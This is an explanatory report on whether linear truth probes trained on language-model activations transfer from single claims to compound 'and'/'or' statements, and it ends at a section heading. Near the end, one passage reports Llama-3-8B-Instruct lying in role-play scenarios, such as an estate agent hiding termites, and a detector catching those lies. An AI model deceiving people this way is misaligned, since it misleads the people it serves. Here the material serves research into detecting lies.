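# Whether language models build the truth of "and" and "or" statements from the truth of their parts

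## The question, and how truth is read from a model's activations

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers as they process it. A small classifier trained on those numbers can often tell true statements from false ones. Most of the evidence comes from statements that make a single claim. Much less is settled about statements that join two claims with "and" or "or."

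Take "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Osaka is in Japan". Each is an atomic statement, meaning that it makes one claim, and each is true. Put Paris in Peru and the first becomes false; put Osaka in Norway and the second does. That makes four combinations of true and false, and the combination alone fixes the truth of a compound statement with these two parts:

| Paris part | Osaka part | Paris part **and** Osaka part | Paris part **or** Osaka part |
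|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The "or" in the table is inclusive, so it is true when both parts are true. "And" and "or" differ only in the two middle rows, where one part is true and the other is false, so those rows are where to look for evidence that a model has combined the parts properly. A classifier that responded only to how correct a statement seems overall would still get the top and bottom rows right.

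Suppose a classifier trained on atomic statements also sorts the compounds correctly. Its score might just be the signal for the Paris statement plus the signal for the Osaka statement. Or the model might have computed the truth of the whole sentence and stored it separately from the parts. The two cases can produce very similar scores, and most of the difficulty of the subject is telling them apart.

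The answer matters to anyone who wants to know what a model believes as well as what it outputs. Most ordinary sentences make more than one claim, so a lie detector that works on "Paris is in France" but fails when a second claim is added would be of little use. Nobody could treat its scores as degrees of belief either, because belief in an "and" statement should never be stronger than belief in either of its parts.

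### Activations, and which one to use

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its activation at that layer, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $\boldsymbol{h}_i^{(j)}$ for token $i$ and layer $j$. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In this model, a ten-token statement produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a researcher has to decide which of them to use.

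Researchers usually read the activation at the final token, which in these datasets is the full stop. These models use causal attention, so each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in France and Osaka is in Japan", the activation at "France" can't reflect anything about Osaka, and only an activation at the end of the sentence could hold the truth value of the whole.

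That argument shows only that the information could be there. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for direct evidence using activation patching. They gave Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, two labelled example statements, then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the last statement true, and saved every activation. They then reran the Chicago prompt many times, replacing one activation each time with its saved Toronto counterpart, and recorded how far the swap pushed the label towards TRUE.

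Swaps had a large effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, just before the label. A swap at the end of the statement changes the answer even though the city's name is several tokens back and the request for a label has not yet come. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations there store the statement's truth. In Llama-2-70B, the largest model they tried, the pattern appeared for city statements but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. Their prompts also tested single claims, so for compounds the case for reading truth at the final token still rests mostly on the attention argument. Poulis and colleagues, who use the same token, acknowledge that a model might spread truth over several places or encode it in a way that a linear method misses.

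Researchers agree less about which layer to use. Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 for Llama-2-13B based on their patching results. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses the layer where the gap between true and false activations is largest relative to the spread within each group. That was layer 12 for Llama-3-8B, and Bao and colleagues also got layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B with the same method. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, so they trained a separate classifier at every layer. The choice of layer could determine the result for compound statements. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate in later layers when the statements contained "and", so a layer chosen for atomic statements may be too early.

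### Three ways to find a truth direction

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, here truth, from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector, which points in a direction in the space of activations. If the activations for true statements lie further along that direction than those for false ones, it is a truth direction.

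*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason why a network that only predicts text would encode truth linearly. The paper describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Keeping track of truth helps predict what comes next in such data, and a linear separation between true and false statements emerged in the model.

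Logistic regression is the commonest way to find the weights. Write $h$ for an activation, $\mu$ for the mean activation of the training set and $w$ for the weights. The probe's output is

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w^\top (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ until the outputs match the true/false labels as closely as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. This is the form that Poulis and colleagues use. It has no constant term, so the subtraction of $\mu$ alone determines where the threshold falls.

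The mass-mean probe, or difference-in-means probe, skips the optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average for the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The probe's output is then $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top h)$ on centred activations. Marks and Tegmark proposed this probe to avoid a weakness of logistic regression. If an unrelated feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid the interference. The tilted weights classify the training data well but no longer point along the truth direction.

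Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean and logistic regression probes on city statements and their negations, then tried to alter the model's behaviour by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. In Llama-2-13B, the mass-mean direction moved the model's answers 85% of the way from its usual response to false statements to its usual response to true ones. The logistic regression direction moved them only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction has much effect on the model's output.

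Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions, the loss for the pair is

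$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the squared minimum on the right penalises that. The loss is 0.01 for a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for a pair at 0 and 0. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot just detect the last word. For a new question, they average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and compare the result with 0.5. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

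This loss isn't specific to truth, because other features could also take opposite values on the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that even after the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues suggest using compound statements to settle this. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false side. This method assumes that the model evaluates compounds correctly and that the same direction encodes the result. Burns and colleagues offered it as a possibility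 in principle, but in their own evaluations they tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one.

### Transfer, and what a score means

Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another kind without retraining. This report focuses on transfer from atomic statements to compound ones. Researchers measure transfer in two ways, which can give very different results.

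Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so the threshold doesn't affect it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

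A probe's accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. In an invented example, a probe with its threshold at zero gives two true compounds scores of 3.0 and 2.5, and two false ones 1.5 and 1.0. Every score is positive, so the probe labels all four true and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, but its AUROC is 1. The usual fix is centring, which subtracts the mean activation of the compounds themselves. Here that lowers every score by 2.0 and makes all four labels correct. Bürger and colleagues centre each dataset separately when they first test their directions. Centring is a fair way to test whether a direction transfers, but it overstates how well the probe would work as a practical detector, because someone checking a single new sentence has no set of similar sentences to average.

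The threshold for success also varies. Bao and colleagues count a transfer as successful if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, so "the probe generalises" can mean anything from barely better than chance to perfect. As a control, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights, so the probes detect something the model acquired in training.

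A probe's accuracy might come partly from the wording of the statements. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score can't be interpreted until someone has checked what simpler information could achieve. He trained classifiers, without a language model, on only the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. On statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", the wording alone gave 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is almost no evidence that the model represents truth. On the compound statements about cities, it gave 56% for "and" and 53% for "or", where chance is 50%. A probe that does well on those compounds must be using information from the model, though that could still be the truth of one part rather than of the whole statement.

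### Three answers

The simplest answer is that one direction in a model's activations marks truth for both simple and compound statements. Bürger and colleagues defend this answer. They learn a general truth direction from plain and negated statements, and report that it also separates true from false when "and" or "or" joins two claims, although their training data contained no such sentences.

On another account, the parts keep their own readable truth values and the model computes the truth of the whole from them. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, call this the linear compositionality hypothesis. They report decoding the truth of each half of an "and" statement independently of the truth of the whole, and they find that intervening on one half affects the truth value of the whole. The hypothesis is compatible with a single truth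 direction, because a model could represent the truth of the parts elsewhere in its activations and the truth of the whole along the direction it uses for other statements.

Sceptics hold that probes detect something narrower than truth, so their success on compounds is limited or misleading. Their standard precedent involves negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on the negated versions, as Bürger and colleagues recount. Probes have done better with "and". Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple city statements also work well on pairs of them joined by "and", at least in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same probes did much worse on sentences about how many cities in a list of five are in a given country, a task that uses the same geographical facts but also requires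 the model to count.

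## How the test sentences are made, and what a probe can score without combining the parts

A probe's score on compound statements is hard to judge without knowing what a cruder method would score on the same sentences. The cruder method's score depends on how often each combination of true and false parts appears in the test set, and in the main test sets these frequencies were chosen deliberately.

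### City statements joined by "and" and "or"

Marks and Tegmark built their compound statements from city statements like the Paris and Osaka examples. They took cities with more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list, and wrote one true and one false statement for each city. They chose the country in each false statement at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Without this weighting, statements ending in "China" might mostly be true, and a probe could learn to treat that word as a sign of truth.

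They then joined pairs of statements with two templates: "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]" and "It is the case either that [statement 1] or that [statement 2]". They made 1,500 sentences from each template.

If each part were true half the time, only a quarter of the "and" sentences would be true, and three quarters of the "or" sentences. A probe that always gave the same answer could then reach 75%. To get an even split, Marks and Tegmark made each part of an "and" sentence true with probability $p = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, and each part of an "or" sentence true with probability $q = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.293$. The share of true sentences is then

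$$p^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for "and"}, \qquad 1-(1-q)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for "or"}.$$

They drew the two parts independently, so the truth of one part gives no clue to the truth of the other.

These probabilities determine how common each combination should be. The figures in the table and the scores below for hypothetical probes are this report's own calculations.

| Parts | Share of "and" sentences | Share of "or" sentences |
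|---|---|---|
| both true | 50.0% (about 750) | 8.6% (about 129) |
| exactly one true | 41.4% (about 621) | 41.4% (about 621) |
| neither true | 8.6% (about 129) | 50.0% (about 750) |

One combination of truth values is rare in each dataset, so overall accuracy depends little on how a probe does on it. A probe could misclassify every "or" sentence with two true parts and still score 91%.

### Six topics, and "or" sentences that never have two true parts

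Bürger and colleagues extended the idea to six topics: city locations, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Their "and" sentences use Marks and Tegmark's template and probabilities, with 500 sentences for each new topic.

For five of the six topics, Bürger and colleagues instead build each "or" sentence from two statements about the same subject that can't both be true, such as that Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. They start with a statement, which is true in half of the cases, add a second ending that is wrong for the same subject, and swap the order of the two endings in half of the sentences. As a result, half of the sentences have exactly one true part and the other half have none. Only the scientific facts, which don't share a common sentence pattern, are joined as two independent statements, each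 true with Marks and Tegmark's probability of 0.293.

So for five topics, no "or" sentence has two true parts, and the labels are the same whether or not a model takes "or" to exclude that case. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some models may represent a feature like "close association", as between Beijing and China, which can stand in for truth on simple statements. That feature would also be enough to separate the true "or" sentences from the false ones here, because only the true ones mention the right country for the city.

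Bao and colleagues reuse these datasets, so the same limits apply to their "or" results. They also train their probes on all the atomic statements, which cover every fact in the compounds. A failure on the compounds therefore can't be due to unfamiliar facts. But this also trains the probe to recognise each part separately, which could produce a good score without any combining.

### The score from one part alone

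A probe could plausibly respond only to the second part of the sentence. It reads the final full stop, which comes straight after that part, and Marks and Tegmark found that models store information about a statement at the punctuation that ends it.

On the "and" sentences, this probe is right whenever both parts are true (50%) and whenever the second part is false (29.3%). It goes wrong only when the second part is true and the first is false. Its accuracy is therefore

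$$0.500 + 0.293 = 0.793,$$

or about 79%. The "or" sentences give the same figure, because the probe is right when neither part is true (50%) and when the second part is true (29.3%). On Bürger and colleagues' five sets with rival endings, it would score 75%.

Garg's wording-only classifiers scored far below these figures on the city compounds, so reading only one part of the sentence is a more serious rival explanation than reading the wording. In the first version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues report that their best detector averaged 75% on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. A probe could reach that average by combining the parts imperfectly or by mostly following one part.

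The one-part probe's AUROC is also 0.793 if ties count as half, because every true "and" sentence has a true second part, while only 41.4% of the false ones do. Bao and colleagues say their compound test requires a model to judge both statements, interpret the connective and apply it, but a probe that used the truth of only one statement would score well above their threshold of 0.5.

### Adding the parts together

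A probe that responds to both parts can do much better, still without combining them logically. It only needs to add up the signals for the parts and compare the total with the right threshold, because "and" is true when at least two parts are true and "or" is true when at least one is.

Give each true part a score of +1 and each false part −1, then add them. The total is +2 when both are true, 0 when one is, and −2 when neither is. In the "and" dataset the average total is $2(2p-1) \approx 0.83$, because most of the parts are true. In the "or" dataset most parts are false and the average is about −0.83. Centring subtracts those averages:

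| Parts | Total | "And" dataset, centred | "Or" dataset, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | +2 | +1.17 | +2.83 |
| exactly one true | 0 | −0.83 | +0.83 |
| neither true | −2 | −2.83 | −1.17 |

If a positive number means "true", every label in both datasets is correct, even though the probe treats "and" and "or" identically. A sentence with one true part has a total of 0 whichever word joins the parts. Only the subtraction makes that number negative in the "and" dataset and positive in the "or" dataset. The information about the connective came from the researcher, who put the two kinds of sentence in separate datasets with different proportions of true parts.

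Marks and Tegmark always centre their data, which makes sense because they are interested in directions and not thresholds. On the additive reading, a probe's score for a compound is only the sum of signals for its parts. Because of the centring, this reading also predicts perfect accuracy on compounds.

The result doesn't depend on the two signals being equally strong, either. If the earlier part's signal is weaker at the final full stop, the centred total still classifies every compound correctly as long as that signal is more than about 41% as strong as the other. Below that, accuracy drops to the one-part figure of 79%. Within either dataset, AUROC stays at 1 for any two positive strengths, because every true compound still scores higher than every false one. Noise in real activations would lower these numbers, but it would also affect a probe that read a properly computed truth value.

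Under the additive reading without centring, sentences with one true part sit right at the threshold, so any small shift common to all compounds moves them to the same side. If the shift is towards "true", the probe gets 100% on "or" and 59% on "and", and if it is towards "false", the two figures swap. The probe could therefore score very differently on the two connectives even if the model evaluates neither of them.

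### What a sum leaves out

It takes only one further step to turn such a sum into a real "and". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how neural networks could compute many logical functions with few neurons. Their simplest example uses one neuron and codes each part as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

$$x_1 \wedge x_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

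The expression inside the brackets is 1 when both parts are true, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is. ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, replaces the −1 with 0. A sentence with one true part then has the same value as a sentence with none, as it should if the value represents whether the whole sentence is true. Before ReLU, the expression only counts the true parts, so the two sentences have different values.

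Hänni and colleagues also distinguish two senses in which activations can represent a feature linearly. A feature is linearly separable if some direction puts all the positive cases above all the negative ones. It is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if the dot product with some direction, plus a constant, is always within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value, 1 or 0. A plain sum of the parts makes "and" linearly separable, but it can't make $\varepsilon$ smaller than 0.25.

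To see why, write $s_{TT}$ for the reading when both parts are true, $s_{TF}$ when only the first is, and so on. Any reading that adds a contribution from each part to a constant must satisfy

$$s_{TT} + s_{FF} = s_{TF} + s_{FT}.$$

The correct values for "and" are 1 and 0 on the left, and 0 and 0 on the right. The two sides differ by 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, which means at least one error must be 0.25 or more. The best possible sum gives 0.75 when both parts are true, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. The same limit holds for "or".

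Hänni and colleagues prefer the stricter definition because separable features can be useless to the rest of the network. The gap between positive and negative cases may be tiny, and they prove that in some cases no further layer of the kind they study could make the "and" or "or" of such features even separable. A network can compute both from features that meet the stricter definition. A probe's perfect AUROC shows only that a feature is separable.

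The correct value for "exactly one part is true", called exclusive or (XOR), is 0 when the parts are both true or both false, and 1 when they differ. A sum of separate scores for the two parts cannot separate these cases, because the two mixed readings must have the same total as the other two and so cannot both be higher. The best-fitting sum gives 0.5 in every case, which provides no information. XOR is therefore the natural test of whether the activations contain anything beyond separate signals for the parts.

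### Tests that could tell a sum from a combined result

A study could begin by reporting the probe's average score for each of the four combinations. Accuracy for each combination isn't enough, because the centred sum gets all four right. Under the additive reading, the average of the two mixed scores is halfway between the score for two true parts and the score for two false ones. If the probe reads the truth of the whole, the mixed "and" sentences should score like those with no true part, and the mixed "or" sentences like those with two. In statistical terms, this shift away from the midpoint comes from an interaction term.

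This comparison has to use raw scores, before $\sigma$ maps them to the range from 0 to 1. Raw scores of 6, 2 and −2 are evenly spaced, as a sum would make them. But $\sigma$ turns them into 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12, which look much like the scores of a model that understands "or".

Setting the threshold on atomic statements and keeping it fixed would stop the researcher from supplying the connective through centring. But a probe could then fail because compounds are long or oddly phrased, even if the model had worked out their truth correctly. Bürger and colleagues found that different types of statement need different thresholds, and that the truth signal weakens as statements get longer. In their data on scientific facts, the squared signal fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, so doubling the length would cut the signal by about 29%. They call this estimate rough, and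 correct for length by multiplying the signal by the square root of the token count.

Matched sentences would avoid most of this. A researcher could join the same two parts once with "both ... and" and once with "either ... or", then compare the scores. The two versions have the same number of words and contain the same claims about the same cities. If the connective only adds a constant to the score, changing "and" to "or" should move the scores for all four combinations of true and false parts by the same amount. If the score tracks the truth of the whole sentence, the change should raise it for sentences with one true part and one false part, and leave the others roughly where they were. Bürger and colleagues' five sets with rival endings don't allow this test, because they have no sentences with two true parts, and joining rival endings with "and" would always give a false sentence.

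A researcher can make XOR labels by relabeling the existing compounds according to whether exactly one part is true, but the mix of sentences has to change. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" dataset, sentences with no true part are so rare that a probe that only sums the two parts could score 91% on XOR labels by predicting "exactly one" whenever the total was 0 or less. Each combination should make up a quarter of the test set. Then sentences with exactly one true part have the same average total as the rest, and a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote applies. By that theorem, when two classes have the same average activation, the best linear predictor under a standard training loss is a constant. Even with this balance, accuracy is a poor measure, because a well-placed threshold gets three of the four combinations right and scores 75%. AUROC is better, because any sum of the two parts scores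 exactly 0.5.

A successful XOR probe would show that the activations contain some combination of the parts, but not that the model had learned to evaluate "and" or "or". XOR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2(x_1 \wedge x_2)$, so it is readable whenever the parts and their "and" are. Hänni and colleagues prove that "and" can appear without any learning, because a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights $\varepsilon$-linearly represents the "and" of every pair of input features, provided that only a few features are active at once. A probe trained directly on XOR labels might pick up a by-product of this kind. Training the same probe on a model with shuffled or random weights would only partly rule this out, because random weights also destroy the truth signals for the parts. Bao and colleagues' random-weights control covered only single claims.

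## The view that one truth direction serves simple and compound statements

The simplest way for a model to handle "and" and "or" would be to compute whether the whole sentence is true, then represent the result the same way it represents the truth of "Paris is in France". Later layers could use that representation regardless of what kind of sentence produced it. If models work like this, a direction learned only from single claims should also separate true compounds from false ones. In several open models it does, though a sum of signals for the parts could produce much of the same evidence.

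### A truth signal that becomes more general with depth and size

The earliest evidence comes from plots by Marks and Tegmark, who used principal component analysis (PCA) on each of their datasets. PCA finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using any labels. They plotted each dataset along its top two directions and coloured the points by truth. In the first layers of Llama-2-13B, the plots showed no useful pattern. True and false statements separated quickly in the early-middle layers, but statements with a more complicated logical structure, such as two claims joined by "and", separated in later layers.

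The relationship between the datasets' truth directions also changed with depth. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further up and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent how closely a city and a country are associated, which indicates truth in "is in" statements but falsehood in "is not in" statements, and that later layers add a more abstract feature that fits both. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that factual truth separates from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) only in the middle layers.

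Larger models showed a similar progression. Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" with statements that used "smaller" instead. Llama-2-7B grouped them by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Llama-2-13B separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Llama-2-70B separated true from false along a common direction for both.

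Probes also transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained on the number comparisons scored above 95% on Spanish vocabulary, which has no obvious connection to number size. The probes were not just detecting likely text. Marks and Tegmark trained another set of probes to tell probable from improbable continuations of non-factual text, and these did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, Llama-2-70B's most probable ending for "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false.

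Only two of Marks and Tegmark's eleven true/false datasets contain compounds, so the average improvement with model size is weak evidence about "and" and "or". The plots of "and" sentences are more direct evidence, but a plain sum of the parts' truth values could also produce them. Sentences with two true parts would lie at one end, so colouring the points by the truth of the whole sentence would show a clean split between them and the rest. The delay is also inconclusive, because information about the first part has to travel from the middle of the sentence to the final full stop, which takes extra processing whether or not the model then combines it with the second part.

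### Splitting the truth signal in two

Probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones, which looked like good evidence against any general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the truth signal into two components. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

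$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, which absorbs its topic and wording. The truth label $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative datasets and −1 for negated ones. The model therefore allows four shifts away from the mean:

| Statement | Shift from the dataset's mean |
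|---|---|
| affirmative and true | $t_G + t_P$ |
| affirmative and false | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| negated and true | $t_G - t_P$ |
| negated and false | $-t_G + t_P$ |

Bürger and colleagues choose the two directions that minimise the total squared distance between these approximations and the real activations, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. The solution is especially simple if each dataset also has as many true statements as false ones. Let $d_A$ be the average gap between true and false affirmative statements, and $d_N$ the average gap for negated ones. By this report's own calculation,

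$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{4}.$$

Apart from its length, $t_G$ is the average of two mass-mean directions, one learned from affirmative statements and one from negated statements. Any difference between the two goes into $t_P$.

The earlier failures now make sense. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G + t_P$. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

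$$(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the lengths are equal, the probe is no better than chance.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a clear case of this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, so they were partly opposed. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements.

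Bürger and colleagues tested their two directions on topics left out of training, centring each dataset separately. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well but got nearly all negated ones wrong, as their two-direction model predicts. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Llama-2-13B-chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct.

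The general direction also worked on some statements unlike the training data. True and false number comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated. A detector based on $t_G$ classified "larger than" statements with 98% accuracy and "smaller than" statements with 97%, without training on either. In role-play scenarios where Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes lied, such as one about an estate agent hiding termites, the same detector separated clear lies from clear truths with 95% accuracy. In the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Bürger and colleagues give an accuracy of 82% for complex real-world lies.

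### Whether compounds need a third direction

The equation for the two directions covers only affirmative and negated statements. If "and" and "or" depended on a separate truth signal, adding compounds to the analysis should reveal at least one more direction. Bürger and colleagues used PCA to look for additional directions. They first centred each dataset, then averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. With six topics, this gave twelve averages for each type of statement.

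With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. Adding negated statements made a second component important, and the first two together explained more than 60% of the variance. These two components closely matched the directions from the least-squares fit, with cosines of 0.87 for $t_G$ and 0.93 for $t_P$. Adding the "and" and "or" sentences produced no significant third component.

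They then trained a single truth direction on more and more types of statement. A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities transferred to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed that failure and also made the direction better at separating true from false "and" and "or" statements. Adding the "and" and "or" statements helped only a little more. Simple statements were therefore enough to learn nearly all of what a single direction can achieve on compound ones, which strongly supports the one-direction view.

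But the additive reading makes the same predictions. To see why, code a true part as $x = +1$ and a false part as $x = -1$. The truth of the whole sentence, coded in the same way, is

$$\tau_{\text{and}} = \tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 - 1), \qquad \tau_{\text{or}} = \tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 1).$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is the interaction term, which is +1 when the parts have the same truth value and −1 when they differ. If a model represents the truth of the whole along $t_G$, both the sum $x_1+x_2$ and the product shift the activation along $t_G$. If it only adds up signals for the parts, only the sum shifts the activation. Either way, true and false compounds differ along directions the model already uses for single claims, and PCA should find no third component.

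The PCA also counts against the model storing the interaction term in a prominent direction of its own. By this report's calculation, the term averages +1 for true sentences in the "and" datasets and about −0.66 for false ones. A strong interaction signal should therefore survive the averaging and appear as a new component, though a weak one could still be among the smaller components.

Bürger and colleagues also removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the training activations and learned a new truth direction from what was left. When they trained only on affirmative and negated statements, the direction no longer transferred to "and" and "or" sentences. It transferred to both again when they added "and" sentences to the training data. They acknowledge that compounds may therefore involve further linear structure, but consider it minor because it adds little to the separation that $t_G$ already achieves.

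The leftover signal can't be mainly the interaction term, which is the product of the parts' truth values. On average, the product is higher for true "and" sentences than for false ones, but lower for true "or" sentences than for false ones, so a direction that relied on it would rank true sentences below false ones for one of the two connectives. The signal must have the same sign for both. The truth of the whole sentence fits, and so does the sum of the parts' truth values, if a claim embedded in "It is the case both that..." leaves a slightly different trace from a claim standing alone.

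The two explanations differ in where sentences with one true part should fall along $t_G$. The PCA can't show where they fall, because it puts "and" sentences with one true part and those with none into a single "false" group. The AUROC comparisons can't show it either, because they use only the label of the whole sentence.

### From good separation to 75% accuracy

Bürger and colleagues had to stop centring each test set separately to build a practical detector. Their detector, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), learns $t_G$ and a second direction that distinguishes negated from affirmative statements. It measures how far an activation lies along each direction, corrects the measurement along $t_G$ for sentence length, and fits a logistic regression to the two measurements. The second measurement lets the detector use different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements.

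They compared TTPD with logistic regression and CCS in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training all three only on affirmative and negated single claims. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Test statements | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims on an unseen topic | 93.9% ± 0.3 | 94.5% ± 0.7 | 82.3% ± 5.6 |
| "And" and "or" sentences | 75.1% ± 0.4 | 70.2% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 3.6 |

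TTPD outperforms logistic regression only on the compounds, by about five points, which supports the idea that isolating $t_G$ helps with new types of sentence. Its accuracy still falls by almost 19 points from one row to the other, even though its training data covered the compounds' topics.

Some of that drop may come from the threshold. TTPD sets its threshold using affirmative and negated sentences, not long compounds beginning "It is the case both that". A direction could therefore rank most true compounds above false ones and still put too many compounds on one side of the threshold. Bürger and colleagues add that using $t_P$ as well as $t_G$ could raise accuracy if the polarity of each statement were known.

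Even so, a probe could score at least 75% without evaluating "and" or "or". The scores below are this report's calculations for noise-free probes on Bürger and colleagues' twelve compound datasets, weighted equally. The first two probes add the truth values of the parts and compare the sum with a fixed threshold, so their results depend on whether sentences with one true part fall just above or just below it.

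| Idealised probe | "And" datasets | "Or" datasets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts, one true part counts as true | 58.6% | 100% | 79.3% |
| Sum of the parts, one true part counts as false | 100% | 51.4% | 75.7% |
| Second part only | 79.3% | 75.7% | 77.5% |

Noise would lower all of these accuracies, so TTPD's average could reflect a rough sum of the parts' truth values, the truth of one part, or the truth of the whole sentence with a badly placed threshold. Clear support for the one-direction view would require accuracy well above 80% on both "and" and "or" statements, with a threshold fixed in advance.

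### Transfer across probe types and larger models

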